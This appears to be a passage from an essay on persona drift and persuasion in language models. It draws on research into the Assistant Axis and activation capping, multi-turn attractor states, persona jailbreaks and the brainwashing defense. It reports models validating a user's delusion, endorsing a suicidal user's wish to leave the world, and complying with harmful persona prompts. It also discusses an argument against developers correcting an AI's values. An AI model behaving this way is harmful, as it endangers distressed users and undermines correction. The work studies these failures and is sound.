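Persona drift occurs when, during a conversation, a model moves away from its default character as a helpful and harmless assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, found a way to measure this drift inside the model (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026).

The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a ghost. For each character they collected 1,200 answers, kept those in which the model had taken on the part, and averaged the activations, the intermediate numbers in the model's calculations. They also averaged the activations for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the line that runs from the average of all the characters to the average for the default assistant.

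Any reply then has a position on this line, just as any town has a latitude. The position leaves out everything else about the reply, as latitude leaves out how far east a town is.

Lu and colleagues had good evidence that the line is meaningful. A separate statistical search for the main way the characters differed produced a similar line, with consultants and reviewers near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. Moving the activations along the line also changed how the models behaved. Normally, if someone told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

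To study drift, they had three commercial and open models play users, and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four kinds of topic. The three models being tested stayed close to their default in coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it when a user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed whether an AI system could be self-aware. All three did this with every simulated user, and none of the users was deliberately trying to break the model's training.

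In one of the separate case studies, a user believed they were awakening an AI mind, and their family was worried. Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. In another, Llama encouraged a user's suicidal remarks instead of treating them as an emergency.

Distance from the assistant persona doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen a role, had it answer a harmless question, and then made a harmful request. Qwen tended to comply more often when its first reply was further from the assistant persona, but the correlation was only moderate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

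### Whether pressure accumulates

The prisoners Schein studied yielded to pressure that built up over months. If a long conversation affected a model in the same way, the model's position at the twelfth turn should depend heavily on the previous eleven.

Lu and colleagues tried to predict each reply's position on the axis from the meaning of the user's latest message. They measured success with R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if the messages don't help. R² was between 0.53 and 0.77, which is high for this kind of data. The same messages were poor predictors of how the position had changed since the model's previous reply, with an R² of about 0.10.

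On this evidence, a model's position on the axis depends more on the current turn than on the accumulated effect of earlier ones. A model that sounds strange at turn 12 may do so mostly because of what the user wrote at turn 12.

The 0.10 is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. If a model's position follows the latest message, the change between two replies depends on two messages, but the researchers predicted it from only one. A very emotional message, for example, will move the model a long way if the previous message was about tax forms and hardly at all if the previous one was just as emotional. The poor prediction therefore fits the thermometer picture, but it also fits some pictures in which pressure accumulates.

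Pressure can also accumulate outside the model because, as Lu and colleagues point out, what a user writes depends on the conversation so far. A lonely person may write something guarded at first, get a warm reply, and write something more intimate. Each reply then follows the latest message closely, yet the conversation ends somewhere neither side would have reached in one step. A late message also carries clues about earlier ones, so the calculation can't fully separate their effects. One could send the message from turn 12 to the model in a fresh conversation and compare the replies.

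One case study gives more direct evidence that a model can recover from persona drift. The user first cast Qwen as a dealer in inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Qwen's position moved back towards the assistant end, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. The original instructions were still in the context, but a few practical questions had largely offset them. That would be hard to explain if the earlier pressure had simply accumulated.

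The form of the conversation can also affect how gradual a change looks. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked 300 conversations over five turns each. When users asked models directly for an opinion, the models usually said at first that they had none, and many gave in over the following turns. When users argued a case instead, the models conceded points from the first turn, so little resistance remained for later turns. Geng and colleagues likewise found that after an early stage, beliefs generally stayed stable even when the context grew much longer.

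This account doesn't necessarily contradict the Bayesian formula for many-shot prompting, in which every example adds to the total. A hundred examples of the same conduct all push the model in one direction, whereas most conversations change direction. If every message in a conversation pushed the same way, the effects might well accumulate, but the experiments on drift weren't designed to test that.

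### Keeping the model near its default

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by setting a floor on the model's position. They call this activation capping. At chosen points in the calculation, software applies the rule

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, h·v is the current position on it, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and the position is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 2, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds 3 along v and raises the position to 5. The activations don't change in any other direction.

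The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the replies in their original collection, which was about the level of the default assistant's average reply. They then gave Qwen and Llama 1,100 prompts telling them to take on a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

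The reduction is substantial, but those prompts had originally succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. They were also single prompts. The evidence for long conversations consists of case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping switched on. Qwen then stopped reinforcing the user's delusion, and Llama responded to signs of distress by suggesting that the user seek contact with other people. These results are encouraging, but the replays are few, and a real user would have reacted to the new replies.

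Capping held one measurement near its usual value, and this was enough to change the outcome even though the user's messages and the model's weights were the same in both versions. At least in these cases, much of the trouble seems to have come from the character the model had taken on rather than from any argument the user made.

### Where conversations settle

In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from different starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for similar states in 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning and removed the part that came from the topic.

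When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began in much the same region as other models' replies and ended in a region of their own. This also happened when the researchers didn't assign the copies opposing sides, and repeated runs ended in comparable places. The regions were fairly broad, so "attractor" is a looser term here than in mathematics. But the results suggest that a long conversation can move a model towards habits it already has without anyone steering it.

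Ko and Geiping tested influence by having different models debate each other. They scored each model's last reply on a scale where 0 was where the model ended up alone and 1 was where its partner ended up alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Claude's partners also picked up some of its style and began to comment more on the conversation itself. The scores capture only part of the change, because the models also moved a long way in directions that led to neither endpoint.

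The models differed in whether and how their opinions changed. Grok kept a strong position throughout, while several other models drifted towards neutral ones. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. A model can therefore pick up its partner's manner without adopting the partner's opinion, or soften its own opinion without coming to agree.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran tests in *Inter-Agent Influence* where one model had to approve another's proposals. They found that deception changed decisions most, and that persuasion changed them more than threats did.

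### What developers report, and newer models

A conversation can run off course without anyone steering it. According to Ko and Geiping, Anthropic found that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90 percent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to an exchange of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm, and the increases compounded. If so, the history of the conversation mattered a great deal, even though each reply may have responded mainly to the one before it.

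*The Assistant Axis*, by Anthropic researchers and their co-authors, says that training after the first stage "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. It suggests that developers could monitor a model's position on the axis during use, but describes building capping into products as an open challenge. None of the three models studied was a leading commercial system, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models use.

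Companies have released several generations of models since Geng's experiment. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) includes a preliminary test of six commercial models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a wolf. When a player they trusted accused another, the models still became more suspicious of the accused, but less so than smaller models did. When they distrusted the accuser, they became less suspicious of the accused. A sensible human player would also consider who was speaking. But an accusation is much shorter than ten rounds of argument, and Werewolf has a correct answer, unlike the artists' dilemma.

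## Do people resist better than models?

Of the roughly 4,460 American prisoners who survived the camps in Korea, 21 refused to go home. GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that people are far steadier than models. The gap is much smaller where researchers have measured both in similar ways. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has an explanation of why people would be steadier.

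### Reasoning through a conflict of norms

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière notes that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these norms can conflict. For example, if a student wants to rehearse one side of a debate on a hateful motion, a more helpful answer may also do more harm. Millière thinks the most persistent attacks on models set up such a conflict and then draw attention to the wrong norm.

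People face conflicts of this kind all the time. Millière borrows an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which someone can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. The promise still matters, but anyone who weighs it against the accident will break it. Or suppose an employee gets a call from someone who says he is a colleague, locked out of his files an hour before a deadline. Her first impulse is to help, but she can also stop and ask what would happen if he were lying, and whether there is a safer way to get him the files.

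In Millière's account, an ordinary model has only the impulses. Training rewards certain kinds of reply to certain kinds of request, which gives the model dispositions to respond in those ways. When a request triggers two competing dispositions, the wording determines which one the model follows. He calls this training shallow, partly because it leaves the unwanted abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach. It also works mainly for requests that resemble the training examples, so developers have to defend against each new attack after somebody discovers it.

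According to this argument, people often give in to manipulation, but they have a general ability to resist it that works even on tricks they have never seen, whereas a model has a collection of habits.

### When deliberation fails

Millière accepts that con artists fool people in much the same way. Deliberation often fails under time pressure, a heavy workload or emotional distress, or when people care too much about how they look to others. But he argues that deliberation still explains why people do better than models, and that officials trained to guard national secrets are remarkably hard to fool.

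But he doesn't give success rates for the same trick on people and on models. His comparison depends on how hard it is to imagine a person falling for the prompts that fool chatbots. Attackers wrote those prompts for chatbots, so a fair test would also include tricks that con artists devised for people.

Dr. Vincent's cell closely matched the conditions under which deliberation fails, since he went eight days without sleep while his cellmates shouted at him. Millière's argument therefore implies that people will resist manipulation well at a desk but badly in a prison, and it gives little reason to expect a prisoner to do better than a model.

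Deliberation doesn't always help people resist. When an instructor asked a priest about who made his bed at the mission, he was inviting the priest to notice a real conflict between his ideals and his life, and to reason about it. People can also resist without weighing norms, for instance by shrugging off a lecture. In Korea, mutual support and a suspicion of ideology may have done more than reasoning to keep prisoners from converting.

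### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which gives researchers a way to test Millière's claim. He looked at two early examples. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes wrote down a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In one test, OpenAI's o1 failed to defend against 28 percent of the strongest attacks. But he was more hopeful about a method that trains models to reason about the developer's safety rules, because it reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. If that method keeps improving, shallowness may turn out to be a fault of certain training methods rather than of models themselves.

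In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models factual multiple-choice questions, then challenged each correct answer eight times with lines such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagreed. Almost none of the challenges contained any information, so a model that changed its answer was clearly making a mistake, which would not be clear if the questions had been dilemmas.

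Eight of the nine models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason in this way. That count slightly overstates the result, because it relies on a score that penalises early mistakes more heavily than later ones. DeepSeek-R1 is one of the eight by that score, but its average accuracy under challenge was a little below GPT-4o's. GPT-OSS-120B kept its answer through all eight challenges on 95 percent of the questions it had got right. Claude 4.5 did so on only 48 percent, although it started with more correct answers than any other model. Reasoning seems to help most models, but the large differences between reasoning models must have some other cause.

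*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had models try to persuade one another and found that they were generally harder to persuade with reasoning switched on. They also gave way more often on subjective questions than on objective ones. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that the three models they tested were too confident in their first answers but gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them. How resistant such a model seems may therefore depend on whether anyone has disagreed with it yet.

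### People and models on the same scale

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. People who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them 26.5 points.

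*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used a scale from 0 to 100. The other system always opposed the model's first answer, so the best human comparison is with the people who disagreed at the start. The ranges for models cover debate and five methods of persuasion.

| Who was persuaded | Average movement, in points |
|---|---|
| People who first disagreed, average conditions | 15.2 |
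| People who first disagreed, most persuasive conditions | 26.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.6–13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.5–19.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.7–25.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.0–35.6 |

Whether people resist better depends a lot on the model. GPT-5 moved further than people did even in the most persuasive conditions, while GPT-OSS-120B moved less than people did in average ones.

The models' figures are probably too high for a fair comparison. The human figures are net of the change in a control group, and the models' figures don't appear to be. Geng and colleagues also chose questions on which models tend to disagree, including requests that one model accepted and another refused. Models may be less settled on such questions than most people are on housing or immigration.

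The results are similar when measured by the share of people who changed sides. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. The models in Geng and colleagues' experiment changed between 15 and 73 percent of their stated beliefs.

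These people were sitting at their own computers, and nobody was frightening them or keeping them awake. Yet false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. The number of claims mattered more, and the AI systems averaged about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than coached champion debaters. People can deliberate in these conditions, but apparently many don't deliberate enough to notice a false claim.

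*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested models on arguments that people had already judged. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. They told eight models to play the original poster and asked them whether each reply had changed their view.

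Half the replies had persuaded a poster, so a model as easily persuaded as the posters would answer yes half the time. The error rates imply that GLM-4.7 answered yes to about 33 percent of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to about 80 percent. MiniMax-M2.5 came very close to half, but often answered yes to different replies from the ones that had persuaded posters. Agreement between models and people was only slightly better than chance. People were more often persuaded by replies that raised something new, and models by replies that stayed close to the original post. Some of this may reflect how the models act a part, since they were playing a stranger whose opinion they had just read.

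People's beliefs also change differently from models' over a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) recorded people's beliefs turn by turn and compared them with those of models simulating people. The models scored 64 for human-likeness, while a human reference scored 80.

People also give way when no one offers an argument. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, participants heard everyone else in a group give an obviously wrong answer and went along with it about 32 percent of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses this figure as the human baseline for a similar test, in which a model sees seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The main version of the test doesn't let the model reason before answering, so it leaves out the ability that matters most to Millière. In *A Quantitative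 Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked leading models the same question many times with and without a false consensus. They compared the full spread of answers in both conditions, which let them separate conformity from chance, and confirmed that these models conform too.

### Recruits who could leave

Most recruits to religious movements face more persuasion than they would in a short chat, but unlike prisoners, they can leave. Critics often described the methods of the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, as brainwashing. The sociologist Eileen Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) follows about a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in Britain in 1979. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did left within about two years.

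This is strong evidence against the idea that such methods are irresistible, especially since the guests had been interested enough to come. But joining meant changing one's whole life, so a guest could have left on Sunday with a better opinion of the Church's theology and still be counted as having resisted.

### Why the cases can't be ranked

A prisoner who refused repatriation gave up his family and country, possibly for good, while a model loses nothing by changing an answer. The experimenter also asks for the answer while the persuasive text is still in the context. The closest equivalent in the camps was signing a peace petition or adding a line about peace to a letter, and between 10 and 70 percent of the prisoners did something of the kind.

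A model's equivalent of refusing repatriation would be keeping its new opinion in a fresh conversation with none of the persuasive text. No model would do this, because its weights haven't changed, so by this measure models resist perfectly. People look more resistant if refusing repatriation is instead compared with a model changing its answers during the original conversation.

| Case | Pressure applied | Duration | Share who changed | Compliance or conversion | When the pressure ended |
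|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American prisoners in Korea | Hunger at first, then lectures, informers, rewards and threats | Two years or more for most | 10–70% collaborated at least once; 0.5% refused to go home | Almost all compliance | More than 99% of survivors went home |
| Lifton's 25 Westerners in Chinese prisons | Interrogation, group criticism, often chains and lost sleep | One to five years | All confessed; few kept the new beliefs | Mostly compliance, with some temporary belief | Most moved back towards their earlier views |
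| Patty Hearst | Kidnapping, 57 days in closets, threats | 19 months with or near the group | One person | Disputed | She rejected the group's views within about four months |
| Guests at Unification Church workshops | Lectures and attention from members | Days or weeks | About 10% joined | Conversion, for those who joined | Most who joined left within about two years |
| British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Arguments from a language model | 9 minutes on average | Average shift of 9.4 points | Modest change of attitude | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month |
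| British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Arguments from a language model | Median of 14 minutes | 48% of opponents ended in support | Mostly temporary change of attitude | The average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months |
| Small models shown a persona | Up to 128 example exchanges | One prompt | All three main models adopted the personas | Neither term fits well | Gone in a fresh context |
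| Models in Geng and colleagues | Debate or persuasion by another model | Ten rounds | 15–73% of stated beliefs | Unclear | Gone in a fresh context, unless saved notes carry it over |

The percentages in the fourth column can't be compared directly, because some are shares of people and others are shares of answers. An average shift of 9.4 points could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people shifted a lot.

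### What the prisoners had and the models lack

Hunger and fear explain much of what the prisoners did, and those who complied often had a good reason to, such as getting medicine or being allowed to stop standing at attention. Models can't go hungry, and they changed in response to text alone, which makes their changes look worse. A model has no comparable reason to abandon a correct answer when someone asks "Are you sure?"

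The models in one study also tended to change their answers sooner than Vincent gave in. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) covers six older models and more than 19,000 cases. The model never changed its answer in about a third of the cases, but when it did, 62 percent of the changes came at the first turn. Vincent held out for two days before his first invented confession, and it took him a year or more to start feeling like a criminal.

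Prisoners also had each other. A man who saw a friend cross his fingers during a public confession knew that somebody else still disagreed with their Chinese captors. A model in a chat usually has only the user's messages and its own earlier replies, and once it has given way, those replies also support the user's position. The developer's standing instructions, or a second program that checks the replies, may be the closest equivalent to a fellow prisoner. Either can help, but only if somebody builds it in.

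Many prisoners coped by saying as little as possible, which most experiments on models don't allow. In Geng and colleagues' dilemmas, a model that would normally have said it was unsure had to give an answer that could later count as a change. The British participants had more freedom, since they could leave a conversation after two turns and didn't have to change their rating.

The most important difference in practice may be that an attacker can try again. Millière compares this to guessing a password. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

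1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Each attempt can start with a fresh copy of the model that has no record of earlier attempts, and a prompt that works can then be used on every copy. An interrogator had only one Vincent, who remembered every previous session. The Chinese did have thousands of prisoners to try, and 36 confessions were enough for their propaganda. But the prisoners weren't identical, so what worked on one man might fail on the next.

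A model that resists 99 percent of attempts can therefore be quite unsafe, although we would call a person with the same record very strong-willed. If we could return a person to the same starting state after each failed attempt, they might not do much better than the model.

Finally, researchers didn't study random samples of people or models. Lifton saw only people who had left China, and Barker's guests had agreed to attend a workshop. For their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited paid volunteers and let the champion debaters choose issues they expected to argue well. People who test models often look for questions on which a model might change its answer, because a test it always passes isn't very informative. It's therefore hard to say how often a typical person or model gives way in ordinary life.

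### Recovery

People usually recover from persuasion gradually. In the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the later study, which used other models and participants, 14 percent remained after five to ten months. These results suggest that most of a change fades early and a small part lasts. Recovery varied more among the released prisoners. Some began to recover on the way home, and a few never returned to their old views.

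A model recovers at once if someone opens a new conversation. The evidence on recovery within the same conversation is mixed. *Persuasion Propagation* tested whether a persuaded model kept its new position after eight unrelated exchanges. For the GPT and Mistral models, more changes lasted after a persuasion tactic than without one. The Llama model often changed its position without any such tactic, and these changes almost always lasted. Some apparently lasting persuasion may therefore be a model giving a different answer for other reasons and then sticking to it.

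Chatbots that save notes between conversations are a harder case. Geng and colleagues mention these memory features as a reason for concern, but they measured the models' opinions straight after the persuasion and did not establish how long the changes last. Another of their tests gives some idea of what a note could do. Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers on ten political topics after reading conservative books, and still changed 77 percent when it read only the ten sentences most closely related to each topic. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 17 percent after the books and 10 percent after the sentences.

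So a few sentences can have much of the effect of a whole book, at least on Grok. A memory feature could therefore bring back an argument's effect without saving the entire argument. If it saved a line saying that the assistant and the user had agreed that the street artists should perform, the next conversation might begin from that conclusion without the reasons for or against it. The effect would depend largely on whether the model treated the note as its own opinion or as a record of what somebody had said, so a test would need to compare notes worded each way.

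A fresh start also has a disadvantage. Prison made Father Vechten more alert to guilt, and employees are harder to fool after security training or after being fooled once. A model without memory learns nothing from an attack, so the same text will work on it tomorrow unless the developer blocks that text or trains the model against it.

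## The brainwashing defense applied to a steered model

A developer whose model has done something terrible in a long conversation may want to argue that the user made it do so and that the model isn't really like that. Delgado made the most careful version of this argument for human defendants, so his version is the natural one to apply to a model.

### A conversation with Llama

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies is a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and a simulated user in emotional distress who grows attached to the chatbot. Llama is careful at first and describes its job as giving help and information. Later it tells the user that it has never interacted with anyone like them, though it has no record of other conversations. Its replies gradually move away from its default assistant character. Towards the end, the user no longer wants to talk to anyone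 else, and then speaks of leaving the world behind. Llama endorses this instead of recognising an emergency.

Lu and colleagues trace persona drift to three common sources: a single prompt written to break the model's training, a user who slowly escalates, and a conversation that goes wrong because of its content. Llama's conversation seems to be the third kind. The researchers worry most about this kind because the users aren't seeking harmful replies. The brainwashing defense is hard to apply to these conversations because it assumes a captor.

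### Applying the criteria

Delgado's definition of coercive persuasion starts with a forcible process. Llama's user made no threats, so on an ordinary reading the case doesn't meet the definition. Schein cared more about whether the target could leave, and Llama couldn't. But Llama couldn't have left a conversation about tax forms either, so this test can't distinguish coercive conversations from other ones.

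The process must also be intended to change the target's beliefs. This user wanted company and wasn't trying to change Llama's opinions. The researchers set up conversations that might draw out worrying replies, but they wanted to observe Llama rather than change its beliefs.

Next, the target has to give up its old beliefs for a rigid system that the indoctrinator imposes. Llama's user had no doctrine to impose. The user who thought they were awakening an AI mind fits this condition a little better, because they rejected Qwen's hedged answers until Qwen called them a pioneer. But that user was making up a theory along the way, not imposing a finished ideology as a Chinese prison did.

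The definition also lists six means of persuasion.

| Means | In Llama's conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Llama had only the conversation to go on | Met, but so would any conversation |
| Physical depletion | Llama has no body to starve or exhaust | No clear meaning |
| Assertions of authority | The user appealed to closeness, not authority | Not met |
| Manipulation of guilt | The user's distress may have influenced Llama, but nobody knows whether it can feel guilt | No clear meaning |
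| Peer pressure | There was one user and no group | Not met |
| Cognitive dissonance | A cautious reply would have clashed with Llama's talk of a special bond, but nobody knows whether a clash can make it uncomfortable | No clear meaning |

An experimenter could learn something about the last row by deleting Llama's claim of a special bond from the transcript and checking whether the final reply changes. This test doesn't require knowing what Llama feels.

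Isolation describes the user better than it describes Llama, because the user was withdrawing from other people. In a similar conversation, a user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and Qwen promised to be with them forever and supported their idea of going off-grid. Nobody planned any of this, but the user, if anyone, was being cut off from other views.

Finally, Delgado's defense requires the criminal intent to come from the captor. In one sense it did, since the user expressed the wish to die before Llama endorsed it. But the defense shifts blame from the captive to whoever supplied the intent, so here it would blame the victim, a suicidal person, for what a chatbot told them, which can't be right.

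A deliberate attacker would fit the definition better. Someone who spends an hour coaxing a model into helping with a fraud has a purpose and criminal intent, and is an obvious person to blame. It is still unclear whether the model has acquired an intent of its own or has only complied.

### What the conversation displaced

The defense also requires an earlier self whose intent was replaced. Patty Hearst had one, formed over the nineteen years before her kidnapping. For Llama, the earlier self could be its weights, its default persona, or its conduct in short conversations, and the verdict depends on which we choose.

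If the model's character lies in its weights, the defense fails, because the conversation didn't change them. The same weights produced the careful first reply and the disastrous last one. According to Ferzan, the journalist Jeffrey Toobin takes a similar view of Hearst. He thinks she responded rationally to her surroundings throughout, becoming a revolutionary while held in a closet and a Hearst again in jail. On this view, her captors never replaced her character, which had always included a talent for adapting.

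But weights are an odd kind of self, since many copies can run at once. While one copy of Llama was encouraging this user, others might have been correcting people's spelling. Ferzan discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that raises the same problem. Surgeons transplant half of a man's brain into each of his two brothers, and both wake up with his character and apparent memories. Parfit thought it was fruitless to ask which of them is really the man, and that what matters is how strongly each is connected to him psychologically.

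Ferzan adds that for punishment, which features survive may matter more than how many. She imagines two people caught twenty years after their crimes. Alex has changed in most ways but still has the character that led to his crime. Betty has hardly changed, except that she now puts her desire for power to good use. Alex may still deserve punishment even if Betty doesn't. A fresh copy of Llama, unlike Alex, remembers nothing, but it resembles him in that whatever in its weights led to the last reply is still there.

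The defense is much stronger if the earlier self is the default persona. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with activation capping, which kept Llama near that persona, the model treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. This is better evidence of displacement than Hearst's psychiatrists had, since they couldn't rerun her captivity with one thing changed.

It doesn't show that the user's intent replaced Llama's default character, however. The default may also have contributed to the failure. The traits most similar to it include "supportive" and "diplomatic", and a character inclined to support people might struggle to contradict a user in despair. Lu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the replay is some evidence against it, because keeping Llama closer to the default improved its replies.

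If the earlier self is the conduct people see in short conversations, then anything a model does only in long conversations is out of character, including the last reply, and the defense would excuse all of it. A man who is charming at dinner parties and cruel at home has not had his real self displaced by his family. His manners at dinner are only part of the evidence of what he is like.

### A character made by other people

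The defense therefore works best with the default persona, but Dressler's objection that outside causes shape everyone's character applies to that persona too. Other people produced all of Llama's dispositions. Many people wrote the text from which it learned to imitate characters, and Meta then trained it to act as an assistant.

Lu and colleagues found traces of that assistant in base models, which are trained to predict text but have not yet had assistant training. When they steered two base models towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, the models described themselves more often as supportive professionals, such as therapists or consultants, and less often in religious roles. They conclude that the assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters already represented in the base model, and that later training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

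So we can't distinguish the steered conduct from the default by saying that somebody implanted it. The two do differ in other ways. The default returns in a new conversation and appears across many ordinary topics, while the companion who encouraged the user emerged only after a particular build-up. But these differences show which conduct is typical of Llama, and a person's act can be untypical and still be their own.

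Asking which character the model has made its own doesn't help either. Ferzan cites the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an act only if they have taken responsibility for the kind of process that produced it. People learn to do this partly through childhood. The view might excuse Tania temporarily, since she came into existence within weeks. But Llama's default character had no childhood either, so on this view it may be no more responsible for its careful first reply than for its last.

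Ignorance might be a better defense for Llama than brainwashing. Dressler thought that a converted captive knows what she is doing, whereas Llama apparently missed the emergency. To test this, one could show the user's messages to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the person was in danger. If it answered yes, the model had the ability to recognise the danger, but something about the conversation kept it from doing so.

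We can still prefer the default without deciding that it is more authentic. It treats suicidal people better, and that is reason enough.

### The developer as brainwasher

Critics can also use the analogy to accuse the developer of brainwashing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make this charge about future systems that may have interests of their own. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. The company that builds her monitors her thoughts, erases her memories after bad choices, and adjusts her until she holds the values it wants and feels that they are hers. When she starts to believe it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. Bradley and Saad list "wrongful brainwashing" among ten wrongs they think the company would have to avoid or justify.

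Delgado's definition fits this company much better than it fits Llama's user. The company sets out to change Emma's beliefs, controls her surroundings and imposes its own values. Capping a model's activations is also closer to the popular picture of brainwashing than anything Llama's user typed.

The charge needs a victim, though, and it is unclear whether Llama could be one. Bradley and Saad think that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. They expect some near-term systems to qualify but allow that most may not. In Emma's case, they argue that even a 1 percent chance would require a justification, given how many copies the company makes and how long it runs them.

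The company might reply that it has given Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her, and that benefits to later copies don't compensate the earlier ones. The company might also claim that less scrupulous rivals will win if it slows down. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

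The best reply is that giving someone her first values isn't brainwashing, because there are no earlier values to override. Parents do something like it with every child. Bradley and Saad discuss a more extreme example from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, a conscious spacecraft that comes into existence wanting to dive into the sun for science. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could create Emma with finished values, since the company has to cultivate them through long training. They add that she should in any case have a chance to reflect on her values and perhaps change them.

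How well the reply works depends on when the shaping happens. In the story, Emma is at first so incoherent that Bradley and Saad hesitate to credit her with any beliefs or desires. Training at that stage doesn't override any opinion of hers, but deleting her later belief about domination clearly does. Language models may be similar. A base model can continue a speech by a saint or a swindler, so it is hard to identify a single earlier self that assistant training suppresses. If a finished model defended the same values across many settings, retraining it to reject them would look more like brainwashing, provided it had interests at all.

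### Blame and evidence

Whether Llama deserves blame is a separate question from what a developer can infer from its conduct about its next conversation. For people, we can often answer both questions with the same excuse, as in the character-based theory of excuses that Alldridge considers. If Hearst robbed the bank only because of what her captors did to her, she was less to blame and also unlikely to rob another, since nobody was likely to kidnap her again.

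The law can treat whether a person is to blame and whether he is safe to release as separate questions. Emory cites a District of Columbia law under which the authorities could detain people whom a jury had acquitted as insane. In 1967 a federal appeals court explained that the purpose of this detention was to protect the public and the patient, and to treat him if possible, not to punish him.

This is the usual situation with a steered model, because the same cause can easily recur. Even if we accept the best excuse for Llama, that an unusually intense conversation overwhelmed a good default, any copy with the same weights is liable to fail in similar conversations. A chatbot might have a million conversations a day. If one in a thousand is with someone in this kind of distress, and the model fails in one in twenty of those, it fails fifty people a day. That would make it unsafe to deploy,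 even if all fifty failures were excusable.

A developer who ignored excusable conduct could badly misjudge a model. Lu and colleagues asked three models harmful questions and found that 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the answers were harmful without a persona prompt, compared with 65 to 89 percent with one. A tester who left out the persona results, on the grounds that the persona wasn't the real model, would report that all three were fairly safe, even though anyone who could type such a prompt could get harmful answers from them.

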